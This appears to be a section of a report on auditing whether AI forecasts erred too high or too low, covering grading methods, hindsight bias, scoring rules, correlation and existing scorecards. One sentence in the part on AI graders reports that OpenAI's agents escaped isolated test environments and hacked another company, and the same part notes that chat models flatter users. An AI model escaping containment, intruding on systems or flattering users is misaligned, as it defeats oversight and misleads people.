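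The graders spent most of their effort on errors rather than covering them up, and were sometimes too hard on themselves. In 1957 they called an estimate on Algeria incorrect because it had given a settlement within a year a "somewhat better than even chance" and no settlement came. That outcome didn't show the estimate was wrong, because an event with a 55% chance fails to happen 45% of the time.

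The effort gradually stopped around 1962. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, later wrote that his staff were relieved. Too often, they could compare an old estimate only with a newer one.

His deputy, Abbot Smith, who had written some of the reviews, explained in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) why he thought a full count was impossible. The estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements, most of them so easy that even a score of 95% would mean little. Many of the judgements depended on a condition that was never met. An auditor could count only the important judgements, but people would disagree about which ones were important. Smith thought a hostile critic could compile a long list of errors and a friendly critic could compile a massive list of successes.

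### A count that worked

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did much of what Smith had thought impossible. They examined reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had already done the hardest part by giving each unconditional forecast a probability as they drafted, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely" and 9 in 10 for "almost certain". The exceptions were forecasts with words like "could" or "might", which the analysts considered too imprecise.

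The reports contained 3,881 judgements. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numbers. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then judged whether the events had happened. The outcome was clear for 1,562 forecasts, and after some smaller exclusions Mandel and Barnes analysed 1,514, or 39% of all the judgements.

In 94% of these forecasts, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. They were also underconfident. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes replaced 75% with 90% and 25% with 10%, and made similar changes elsewhere on the scale, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. An auditor who assumed that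 experts are overconfident would have adjusted these forecasts in the wrong direction. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* similarly criticizes analysts' training for warning against overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence.

Numbers also solve a problem that had troubled Smith. He took "probably" to mean a chance of about 60% or 65%, and wondered whether to score such a forecast as 60% wrong or 100% wrong if the event didn't happen. A single case can't settle this, but about 60 to 65 of every 100 events that forecasters called probable should happen.

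The Canadian results also weaken Smith's objection about easy judgements. The analysts did somewhat worse on harder forecasts but still did well. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes used 2,013 forecasts with verbal probabilities translated into numbers. They again found that the analysts were underconfident, and they found no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' skill.

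Most AI forecasts don't state probabilities, so the auditor has to supply them. If events described as "likely" happen 75% of the time, forecasters look too cautious when the auditor reads "likely" as 65% and too bold when the auditor reads it as 85%. The auditor should therefore publish a table assigning a probability to each such word before looking at any outcomes.

### What knowing the outcome does to a grader

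Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), one group of students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who hadn't been told how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%.

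Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across several events, and most of the outcomes he told people were false. Hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. He then asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the increase was still 9.2 points. Telling graders to ignore what they know may therefore achieve little.

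Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The size of the effect is uncertain, but hiding outcomes from graders for part of the work takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

Hindsight makes all missed forecasts look foolish, whether they were too high or too low, so it doesn't necessarily favour the sponsor. But a grader who also knows the sponsor's view can apply hindsight selectively. If the sponsor thinks AI was oversold, the grader may dismiss a forecast that overestimated AI as obvious hype, but excuse one that underestimated it as bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. The grader may also exclude bold forecasts that came true because they now look too easy.

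### Grading one vague forecast

In an invented example, a columnist writes in 2023, "By the end of 2025, AI will be doing the work of junior programmers." By then, AI writes 70% of the routine code that companies used to give to junior programmers, but the companies still employ 90% as many of them as before. Is the forecast right?

One person first extracts the claim, copying the exact words, the date and the surrounding paragraphs, and splits compound predictions into separate ones. Splitting can change the score. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 there would be intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), in which volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions, counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored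 50% on the pair. He would have scored zero if both parts had to be true.

The auditor shouldn't ask the columnist what the sentence meant, because memory changes too. Fischhoff describes a study of people who had predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had.

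A second person, who has the text but no data on the outcome, then writes down what would count as success. "Doing the work" could mean that AI produces more than half of the code that junior programmers would otherwise write. It could also mean that companies have cut more than half of their junior jobs. Both readings are defensible, and they give opposite verdicts, including for a sceptic who predicted the reverse:

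| Forecast for the end of 2025 | If it is about code | If it is about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will be doing the work of junior programmers" | Right | Wrong, too high |
| "AI will not be doing the work of junior programmers" | Wrong, too low | Right |

In the table, the reading about jobs sets a higher bar for AI. An auditor who always chooses the higher bar will find that bold forecasts were too high and sceptical ones were right, and always choosing the lower bar will produce the opposite result. A sponsor who expects overestimates can therefore get that answer by asking the auditor to be strict, and the resulting bias can look like rigour.

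Context may show which reading the columnist meant. If the columnist went on to advise students to choose another career, the forecast was probably about jobs. Otherwise the auditor should keep both readings and report the audit's result under each. It also helps to define common words like "most" and "widely" once for the whole sample, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a particular forecast.

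It's hard to find someone who can write these criteria without knowing roughly what happened, because anyone who understands the forecasts has probably followed the news. An older AI model whose training data ended before the outcome could write a first draft, but a person would still have to check it.

The auditor then removes the author's name, employer and publication from each forecast, because graders might read the same sentence as a sales pitch if it came from the head of an AI company and as a sober warning if it came from a professor. Graders will still recognise some famous forecasts. They should say when they do, so that the auditor can check whether those verdicts differ from the rest.

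#### Two graders and an adjudicator

Two people now grade each forecast separately. Kurzweil's predictions show how much graders can differ. Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions and judged 127 of them (86%) correct. Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, each in a separate random order. Of their verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true. A second group, working separately, put the figure at 30%. Kurzweil graded himself far more generously than the volunteers did, though the comparison is rough because the sets of predictions weren't identical and the volunteers knew whose they were.

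In a later exercise, 34 volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", but all agreed that routine phone calls didn't include high-resolution three-dimensional images. Disagreement between graders can therefore help an auditor find vague forecasts.

The auditor should publish how often the graders agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance. The two Canadian coders both graded 50 of the forecasts and agreed on 90%. If two graders each call 60% of forecasts right, they will agree 52% of the time even if they grade at random, so 90% agreement is 79% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each calls 90% right, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, and 90% agreement is only 44% of the way. Graders who share a bias can also agree often, so it is better to pair people with opposite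 expectations about AI.

Disputes go to an adjudicator, who sees both graders' reasons but not their names. The adjudicator may have more influence than anyone else. Suppose an audit covers 200 forecasts, each either too high or too low, and the graders agree that 85 were too high and 85 too low. The adjudicator decides the other 30, so the final share of overestimates could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%. The sponsor therefore shouldn't choose the adjudicator, and the auditor should also report the result without the disputed forecasts.

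#### When nobody can tell

Some forecasts will remain hard to judge. The volunteers couldn't decide on just over 10% of Kurzweil's predictions, and the outcome was ambiguous for about 20% of the Canadian forecasts with numbers. When American officials kept a running score of political estimates for a year in the 1970s, half of the predicted events never resolved. A grader who must call these right or wrong will be guessing, and may guess the answer the sponsor expects.

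Graders should be allowed to mark a forecast "cannot be resolved", though they can abuse this option. If an audit has 50 overestimates and 50 underestimates, and a grader marks ten of the underestimates as unresolved, the share of overestimates among the remaining forecasts rises from 50% to 56%. The auditor should publish the unresolved forecasts and check whether many more of them come from one camp than from the other.

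Mandel and Barnes also tested how much excluding ambiguous outcomes affected their results. They scored those outcomes as a quarter, a half or three-quarters of an event and recalculated the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. It rose from 0.074 to 0.090, still far better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. An auditor of AI forecasts can run the same test, and should report it if the direction of error depends on how the unclear cases are scored.

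### Half right, or right but late

The annual State of AI Report gives some of its own predictions partial credit. That seems fair when a forecast came partly true, but half a point doesn't record whether the forecast was too high or too low. For example, a grader might give half a point to a forecast that an AI model would pass two exams when it passed one, and also to a forecast that it would pass exactly one of the two when it passed both. The first forecast was too high and the second too low, but their scores would be the same. It is better to grade the event, the amount and the date separately, and to record the direction of each miss.

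Dates often cause disputes. In the CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972), a review of estimates from five years earlier, the reviewers asked how wrong a forecast is if a Soviet weapon appears a year early or late. They had no rule for this and admitted that their grading was subjective.

Smith had earlier used a generous standard. After arguing that no objective count was possible, he listed seven important forecasts of Soviet weapons and concluded that the estimates had given advance notice of every important new weapon that appeared. But the forecast dates were often wrong. The agencies expected jet medium bombers in 1952, but the bombers arrived in 1954. They expected an intercontinental missile to be ready for mass production in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and it entered service in 1960. Smith's standard counts both forecasts as successes, but judged strictly by their dates,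 the first was too early and the second too late. His conclusion also covers only weapons that appeared, so false alarms don't count against it.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders argued that a prediction that comes true two or three years late shouldn't count as wrong. Without a limit on how late a prediction can be, a forecaster who always predicts things too early would have a perfect record, as long as they eventually happen.

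The auditor can set a margin in advance, for example a quarter of the time between the forecast and its due date. A four-year forecast would then count as right if the event came up to a year early or late. The margin must be equal in both directions, and the auditor should publish how many years off each forecast was. If an event hasn't happened by the audit, the auditor can say only that the forecast is late so far.

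### AI models as graders

An AI model can grade hundreds of forecasts cheaply, but people can set up the grading badly. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of isolated test environments and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Muehlhauser, who had done the 2016 audit for Open Philanthropy, then asked Anthropic's model Claude how prescient four early documents on AI risk had been. According to his summary of the results, Yudkowsky's 2006 essay and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were mostly right about what the problem would look like but mostly wrong about the technology.

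Muehlhauser disclosed roughly what he had asked and said he hadn't vetted the answers. His exercise was informal and lacked most of the safeguards above. He ran it because a striking event seemed to vindicate the documents. Claude could see who had written them, and nobody had defined what would count as being right about "the shape of the problem". One document was a 2013 conversation whose participants included Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, who now heads the company that makes Claude. The verdicts may still be correct, but readers can't tell how much these circumstances affected them.

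The wording of the request also matters. Muehlhauser asked how accurate or prescient each document seemed, which hints at success. Another question, about which of its claims were most clearly false, could only turn up failures. Language models also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). In 2023 experiments, several chat models praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. Newer models may do this less, but an auditor shouldn't assume so.

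The sponsor's influence on verdicts is easier to test in a model than in a person, who would remember the first answer. The auditor can submit each forecast in three separate sessions, one with no mention of the sponsor, one with a note that the sponsor thinks AI forecasts were too high, and one with a note that the sponsor thinks they were too low. If 30 of 200 verdicts change and 28 of those move towards the stated belief, that belief is influencing the model, and people should grade those 30 forecasts instead. The auditor can run the same test with and without the forecast author's name.

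A model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, because it may have learned a common opinion about a famous forecast from its training data and repeat it however the auditor phrases the question. Running one model 100 times also doesn't produce 100 independent verdicts. The auditor should have people grade a random sample of the forecasts without seeing the model's verdicts, then check whether the model's errors mostly fall in one direction.

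## How the direction of error is measured

Once the graders have decided which events happened, the auditor turns their list into a finding such as "the forecasts were too low". The same grades can support opposite findings, depending on which calculation the auditor chooses, even though this step looks like the most objective part of an audit because it is arithmetic.

### Signed error and the Brier score

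For forecasts with probabilities, the simplest measure of direction is the signed error, which is the mean forecast probability minus the share of events that happened:

signed error = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and Σ means the sum over all forecasts. A negative result means events happened more often than forecast. The auditor first has to word every event so that "yes" means more progress or more harm. For example, a 70% forecast that no model will pass an exam becomes a 30% forecast that one will.

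The Brier score squares each gap before averaging:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Squaring removes the minus signs, so the score measures accuracy but not direction. To see where a score comes from, statisticians group the forecasts that had the same probability and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

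- Calibration is (1/N) × Σ n(p − f)², where n is the number of forecasts in a group and f is the share of that group's events that happened. It is 0 if events given 20% happen 20% of the time, and so on for every group.
- Resolution is (1/N) × Σ n(f − F)², where F is the share of all the events that happened. It is high if the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. This statistical meaning has nothing to do with resolution in the sense of deciding whether an event happened.
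- Uncertainty is F(1 − F). It depends only on how common the events were, and is largest when half of them happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 50 events, of which ten happen, and an 80% chance to each of another 50, of which 45 happen. Both probabilities were ten points below the observed frequency, so the signed error is −0.10. The Brier score is a good 0.135, which is 0.01 for calibration, minus 0.1225 for resolution, plus 0.2475 for uncertainty. A forecaster who gave all 100 events a 55% chance would have no signed error but a much worse Brier score of 0.2475. An auditor who published only Brier scores would therefore rank the first forecaster far higher without reporting that their forecasts were consistently too low.

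Bias, the lean in one direction, is easy to report separately from the rest of the error. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models on events in simulated worlds from the strategy game Freeciv and compared their scores with those of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. Squared bias made up 29% of the gap, or 21% after correcting for how the questions were selected.

The signed error is also incomplete, because opposite errors cancel out. The Canadian intelligence analysts in the previous section gave probabilities that were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Errors like these can leave the signed error near zero while the calibration term stays large, so an auditor needs both figures.

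A count of hits and misses is worse than either, because the direction of the misses depends on whether the forecasts were above or below 50%, even when the forecaster is unbiased. For example, if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 events, 20 of them happen. When a forecast below 50% counts as a prediction that the event won't happen, this forecaster has 20 misses, all underestimates. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of 100 events will have 20 misses, all overestimates.

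### When twenty forecasts are worth about three

Even a large signed error can be due to chance. Suppose forecasters gave each of 20 events a 20% chance and eight happened. The signed error is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, which looks like a serious underestimate.

If forecasters give each of 20 independent events a 20% probability, the expected number of events is four, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.8. If eight happen, that is about 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number. Eight or more would happen only about 3% of the time if 20% was the right probability, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that the forecasts were too low.

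But suppose the events have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. This means that if one of them happens, the chance of any other rises from 20% to 44%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a paper on how many people's ratings it takes to compare AI models, gives the standard formula for this situation. The variance of an average of N results is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor of

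1 + (N − 1) × correlation

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this factor to calculate how many correlated ratings match a given number of independent ones. For the 20 forecasts, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so they carry as much information as 20/6.7, or about three, independent forecasts. The standard deviation rises to about 4.6 events, which puts eight only 0.9 standard deviations above four. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated events, eight or more would happen about 21% of the time.

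| Correlation between events | Standard deviations above the expected four | Equivalent number of independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |

More forecasts of the same kind hardly help. With a correlation of 0.3, even a million forecasts are worth fewer than four independent ones.

This doesn't show that 20% was the right probability. Eight events out of 20 would also be unsurprising if the right probability had been 40%. The auditor can still report that more events happened than the forecasters expected, but can't say with confidence that the forecasters would make the same error again. A sponsor who expects overestimates should be just as careful with the results of one slow year.

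#### Why AI forecasts are correlated

Many AI forecasts depend on the same few causes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the varied techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He also published OpenAI's measurements of how well its models make those predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from these data that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If better prediction makes models better at most things, anyone who didn't foresee that change will have made forecasts that were too low for coding, mathematics and much else at once.

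The correlation isn't perfect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Those three measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Forecasts about jobs or public harm may be less correlated with benchmark forecasts than benchmark forecasts are with each other, so a mixed sample probably carries more information than a sample of the same size containing only benchmark forecasts.

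An auditor can sometimes estimate the effect of correlation from the results themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for AI tests that contain groups of related questions, such as questions about the same passage of text. This method widens the margin of error if results in the same group tend to miss in the same direction, but it needs many groups. If the auditor puts all the forecasts into one group because they came due in the same fast year, the deviations from the average cancel out and the formula wrongly gives a margin of error close to zero.

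*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models forecast, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in its results. It says this is somewhat less of a concern because its questions come from many different fields. An audit that covers only AI forecasts lacks that variety. If the forecasts all came due within two or three years, the auditor should publish a table like the one above so readers can see how much correlation would make the finding disappear.

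### Numbers and scales

Many AI forecasts are numbers rather than probabilities, such as next year's revenue or the length of the tasks a model will complete. The auditor can measure the error as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice may change the direction. In this invented example, a forecaster predicts how much two companies will earn from AI:

| | Forecast | Actual | Difference | Forecast divided by actual |
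|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $10 million | $40 million | −$30 million | 0.25 |
| Company B | $200 million | $120 million | +$80 million | 1.67 |
| Average | | | +$25 million: too high | 0.65: too low |

The average in the last column is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the errors on a logarithmic scale. Both averages are correct. An investor with equal stakes in both companies cares about the total in dollars, which the forecaster overestimated. Someone who wants to know whether the forecaster understands how fast AI businesses grow should care more about the ratios.

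When a quantity grows quickly, measuring error as the difference between forecast and outcome counts overestimates more heavily than underestimates. If the quantity reaches 10, forecasts of 20 and 5 are both wrong by a factor of two, but the first misses by 10 and the second by only 5. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make this point about epidemics in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, and show that error on a log scale measures how far the forecaster was from the true growth rate. They rescored forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models for 32 European locations. One model that had often overshot did better on the log scale, and the rankings changed noticeably, although the combined forecast of all the teams came first on both scales.

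Bosse and colleagues don't think one scale is right for every purpose, and they suggest using several. But they insist that the choice of scale mustn't depend on the outcomes. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, which matters for forecasts of rare incidents. The usual remedy is to add 1 to every number first, which changes how much weight the small numbers get.

#### Pace ratios

Another measure compares how fast something moved with how fast the forecaster expected it to move:

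pace ratio = (actual − start) / (forecast − start)

A pace ratio of 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) used this measure to grade a scenario its own team had written. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual score was 74.5%. The forecast was only 10.5 points too high, but the pace ratio was 2.5/13, or 0.19, because most of the predicted progress hadn't happened. Measuring progress from the starting point avoids the problem Wohlstetter raised about missile forecasts, which looked accurate because they included missiles that were already in place.

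Pace ratios become unstable when the forecast is close to the starting point. If the true starting score had been 70% instead of 72%, the ratio would have been 0.30. Their plain average can also mislead. If one measure moved twice as fast as predicted and another half as fast, the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which makes progress look faster than predicted. Dividing predicted pace by actual pace instead also gives an average of 1.25, but this makes progress look slower than predicted. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

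#### When forecasters give a range

When forecasters give a whole probability distribution for a number, an auditor can check where in it the outcome fell. If a forecaster is unbiased, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distributions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, did this check for the resolved questions in a tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He reversed the questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a higher percentile always meant faster progress. The pooled outcomes showed no evidence of bias, but only because forecasters' underestimates of progress on benchmarks offset their overestimates of growth in computing power and publications. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to choose between measuring errors as differences or as ratios, since an outcome at the 90th percentile stays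 there on either scale. However, the method ignores how far an outcome fell beyond the edge of the distribution.

### Dates that haven't arrived

Statisticians call an outcome censored if observation stops before anyone can see the outcome. Censoring can make forecasters look too cautious, as in the earlier example of 100 milestones, because milestones reached early enter the record years before those reached late.

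The problem is easier if the forecaster gave probabilities for several dates, because the auditor can work out how likely the forecaster thought each event was by the day of the audit. Levermore (2023) did roughly this with a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. He judged that ten had been reached by February 2023. The median dates for six of those ten were still in the future, so someone who looked only at the successes would have concluded that the experts were too cautious. But the experts had also given many later milestones a small chance of happening early. Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine milestones in total by then, so their forecasts showed little overall bias in either direction.

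Levermore also tested the direction of error by recalculating the Brier score as if the experts had expected everything sooner or later than they did. The actual score was 0.21. It worsened to about 0.27 when he made all the waiting times 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 when he made them 1.5 times shorter. If the experts' forecasts had been much too late or much too early, one of these changes should have improved the score. The test is rough, because he rounded many probabilities down and had to judge some milestones subjectively. It also covers only the first six and a half years of forecasts that reached decades ahead, such as the experts' median of 35 years for winning the Putnam mathematics competition.

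If forecasts started on different dates, the auditor needs a rule for which ones to include at each horizon. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019), which covers studies that stop on a known date, scores each horizon using only the cases that had been under observation for at least that long. In an audit at the end of 2026, a forecast from the end of 2022 could count at horizons of up to four years, and one from the end of 2024 at up to two. The 2024 forecast must stay out of the four-year score even if its event has already happened, because forecasts from that date whose events haven't happened can't be scored at four years until the end of 2028, and leaving out only those would bias the score.

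### Forecasts that lean on purpose

A forecaster may deliberately err in one direction. Suppose a security team has to predict how long a task AI agents will be able to complete next year. It believes that each hour of underestimation will do four times as much harm as each hour of overestimation, because unprepared defenders would suffer more than over-prepared ones. The team then minimizes the expected harm by forecasting its 80th percentile rather than its median, and it should expect to be too high four times out of five. An auditor who finds that 32 of the team's 40 forecasts were too high has measured the direction of error correctly, but hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

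Economists have the same problem in judging whether official forecasters are rational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) shows that the usual tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who thinks one kind of error is slightly worse than the other. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) therefore uses the forecasts and outcomes to estimate how much worse a forecaster would have to consider one kind of error for the forecasts to be rational.

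The security team's forecasts were too high 80% of the time, which would be reasonable if the team considered an underestimate four times as bad as an equally large overestimate. Some ratio can justify almost any constant lean, so the 80% figure alone doesn't establish bias. The auditor should also check whether a single ratio still fits when the forecasts are divided according to something the team knew at the time. Suppose 20 of the 40 forecasts followed a widely reported cyberattack and 20 followed a quiet period. If 16 were too high in each group, the ratio of 4 to 1 fits both. If all 20 were too high after an attack but only 12 after a quiet period, no single ratio fits, and the team was probably overreacting to the news. This test needs many forecasts, and correlation between them makes it harder.

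Caution is also a much weaker excuse for errors in probabilities. Someone who thinks an attack has a 5% chance should say 5%, however terrible it would be, and whoever acts on the forecast can account for the harm by setting a low threshold for action. If the forecaster says 30% to get attention, the auditor should count that as an overestimate. For numerical forecasts, the auditor should accept a deliberate bias only if the forecaster announced it beforehand, for example by calling the figure a worst case. Otherwise the forecaster, or a sponsor who liked the forecasts, could explain any embarrassing record as caution.

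### Too high compared with what?

So far the comparison has been between forecasts and outcomes. People who say that forecasters exaggerated usually also mean that a sensible person with the same information would have predicted less. To test that, the auditor needs a baseline.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% at the start of 2024 and 50% at the start of 2025. A forecaster then predicted 75% for the start of 2026, and the actual score was 68%, so the forecast was seven points too high. Assuming no change would have given 50%, which is 18 points too low, and extending the trend would have given 60%, which is eight points too low. A rival who predicted 80% would have been 12 points too high. The forecaster overestimated, but came closer than the others and was right to expect progress to speed up.

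A baseline of no change is the easiest to define, but almost anyone can beat it in such a fast-moving field. A baseline that extends the trend is harder to beat, but there are many ways to draw a trend. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to its four measures, repeatedly using earlier data to predict later data. For the three measures that had sped up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the other. A single straight line fitted the fourth measure best. An auditor could make forecasters from 2023 look bad by comparing them with the pair of lines, even though nobody in 2023 had any reasoning models from which to draw the second line. The baseline should use only data that existed when the forecast was made, and the auditor should choose it before calculating any results.

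Chance is another common baseline. About 70% of the forecasts that Prieto examined did better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, but the average margin was small, and they scored well below Metaculus's average for questions of this type. He suggests that the AI questions may have been harder. The result also depends on which questions the auditor includes. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a reported Brier score of 0.237 on the site's AI questions, barely better than always saying 50%, came from only a small subset of them. A 50% forecast can also be hard to beat when the true probabilities are mostly well away from 0 and 100%. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, it did better than the average AI model on a set of such questions.

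A rival forecaster is often the fairest comparison, because both people faced the same events with similar information. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their Brier scores over 100 independent questions have to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If one forecaster always gives AI progress a probability 0.1 higher than the other does, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the scores would have to differ by about 0.11. A single fast or slow year for AI progress could easily determine which of the two looks better.

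The auditor should therefore state in the finding what the forecast was compared with. In the benchmark example, "the forecast was too high" could mean that it was seven points above the outcome or 15 points above the trend, and only the difference from the outcome was an error.

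## What existing scorecards of AI forecasts found

Between 2023 and 2026, at least ten people and organisations compared AI forecasts with events. Several found that forecasters had underestimated what AI models could do, and at least two found that forecasters had underestimated how much AI companies would earn. But the scenario AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, according to its own team. Some forecasters also overestimated public alarm and political harm, and several famous predictions about jobs failed. Most of the samples are small, and many graders judged their own forecasts. How accurate the boldest forecasters appear also depends on whether somebody checked their forecasts in early or late 2026.

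### Forecasts that came due by the end of 2025

The early audits found no general tendency to underestimate AI. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. Two years later, he audited the 69 of 111 Metaculus tournament questions that had clearly resolved. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that.

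Prieto doubted that the overestimates revealed much about AI. Some of the computing questions were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about the years since.

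In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The group included experts on these subjects and superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (FRI, 2025) summarises how the forecasters did on them.

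AI models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks. Superforecasters had given scores that high a 7% to 20% chance, and experts 21% to 44%. In July 2025 AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. These are only four outcomes, and they are related. If their correlation were 0.3, they would carry about as much information as two independent ones.

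On the tournament's climate questions, the same people overestimated progress in two technologies, so they weren't cautious about all new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

People who forecast only a year ahead did better on benchmarks. AI Digest, which runs an annual forecasting survey, recruited 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

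| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
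| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Many respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, but for revenue only 58% did.

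These respondents weren't typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their benchmark forecasts were about right, so forecasts from people who expected slower progress would probably have been too low. But the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than the rest.

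In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as in AI 2027, the scenario it published in April 2025. The team averaged its predictions within categories first, which was sensible because seven of the 15 were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%, and their median was 84%, so the team chose the least flattering of the three figures.

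A mistake in a graph made a bigger difference. The team had published a curve for the length of coding tasks that AI would be able to complete, but the curve didn't match the model behind it. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as the correct one, so the forecast was either much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve is used. An auditor should grade the published curve, since readers saw that one, and report the corrected result next to it.

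### How 2026 changed the verdict

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks when forecasters expected AI to do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more cheaply. By January 2026, forecasters who had expected very fast progress were moving their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, had moved his median to late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland had moved his to early 2032. In April both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, because the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was now doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and because new coding agents had impressed them.

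FutureSearch's forecasters had worked on the scenario's timelines and had always expected slower progress. They moved their date by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

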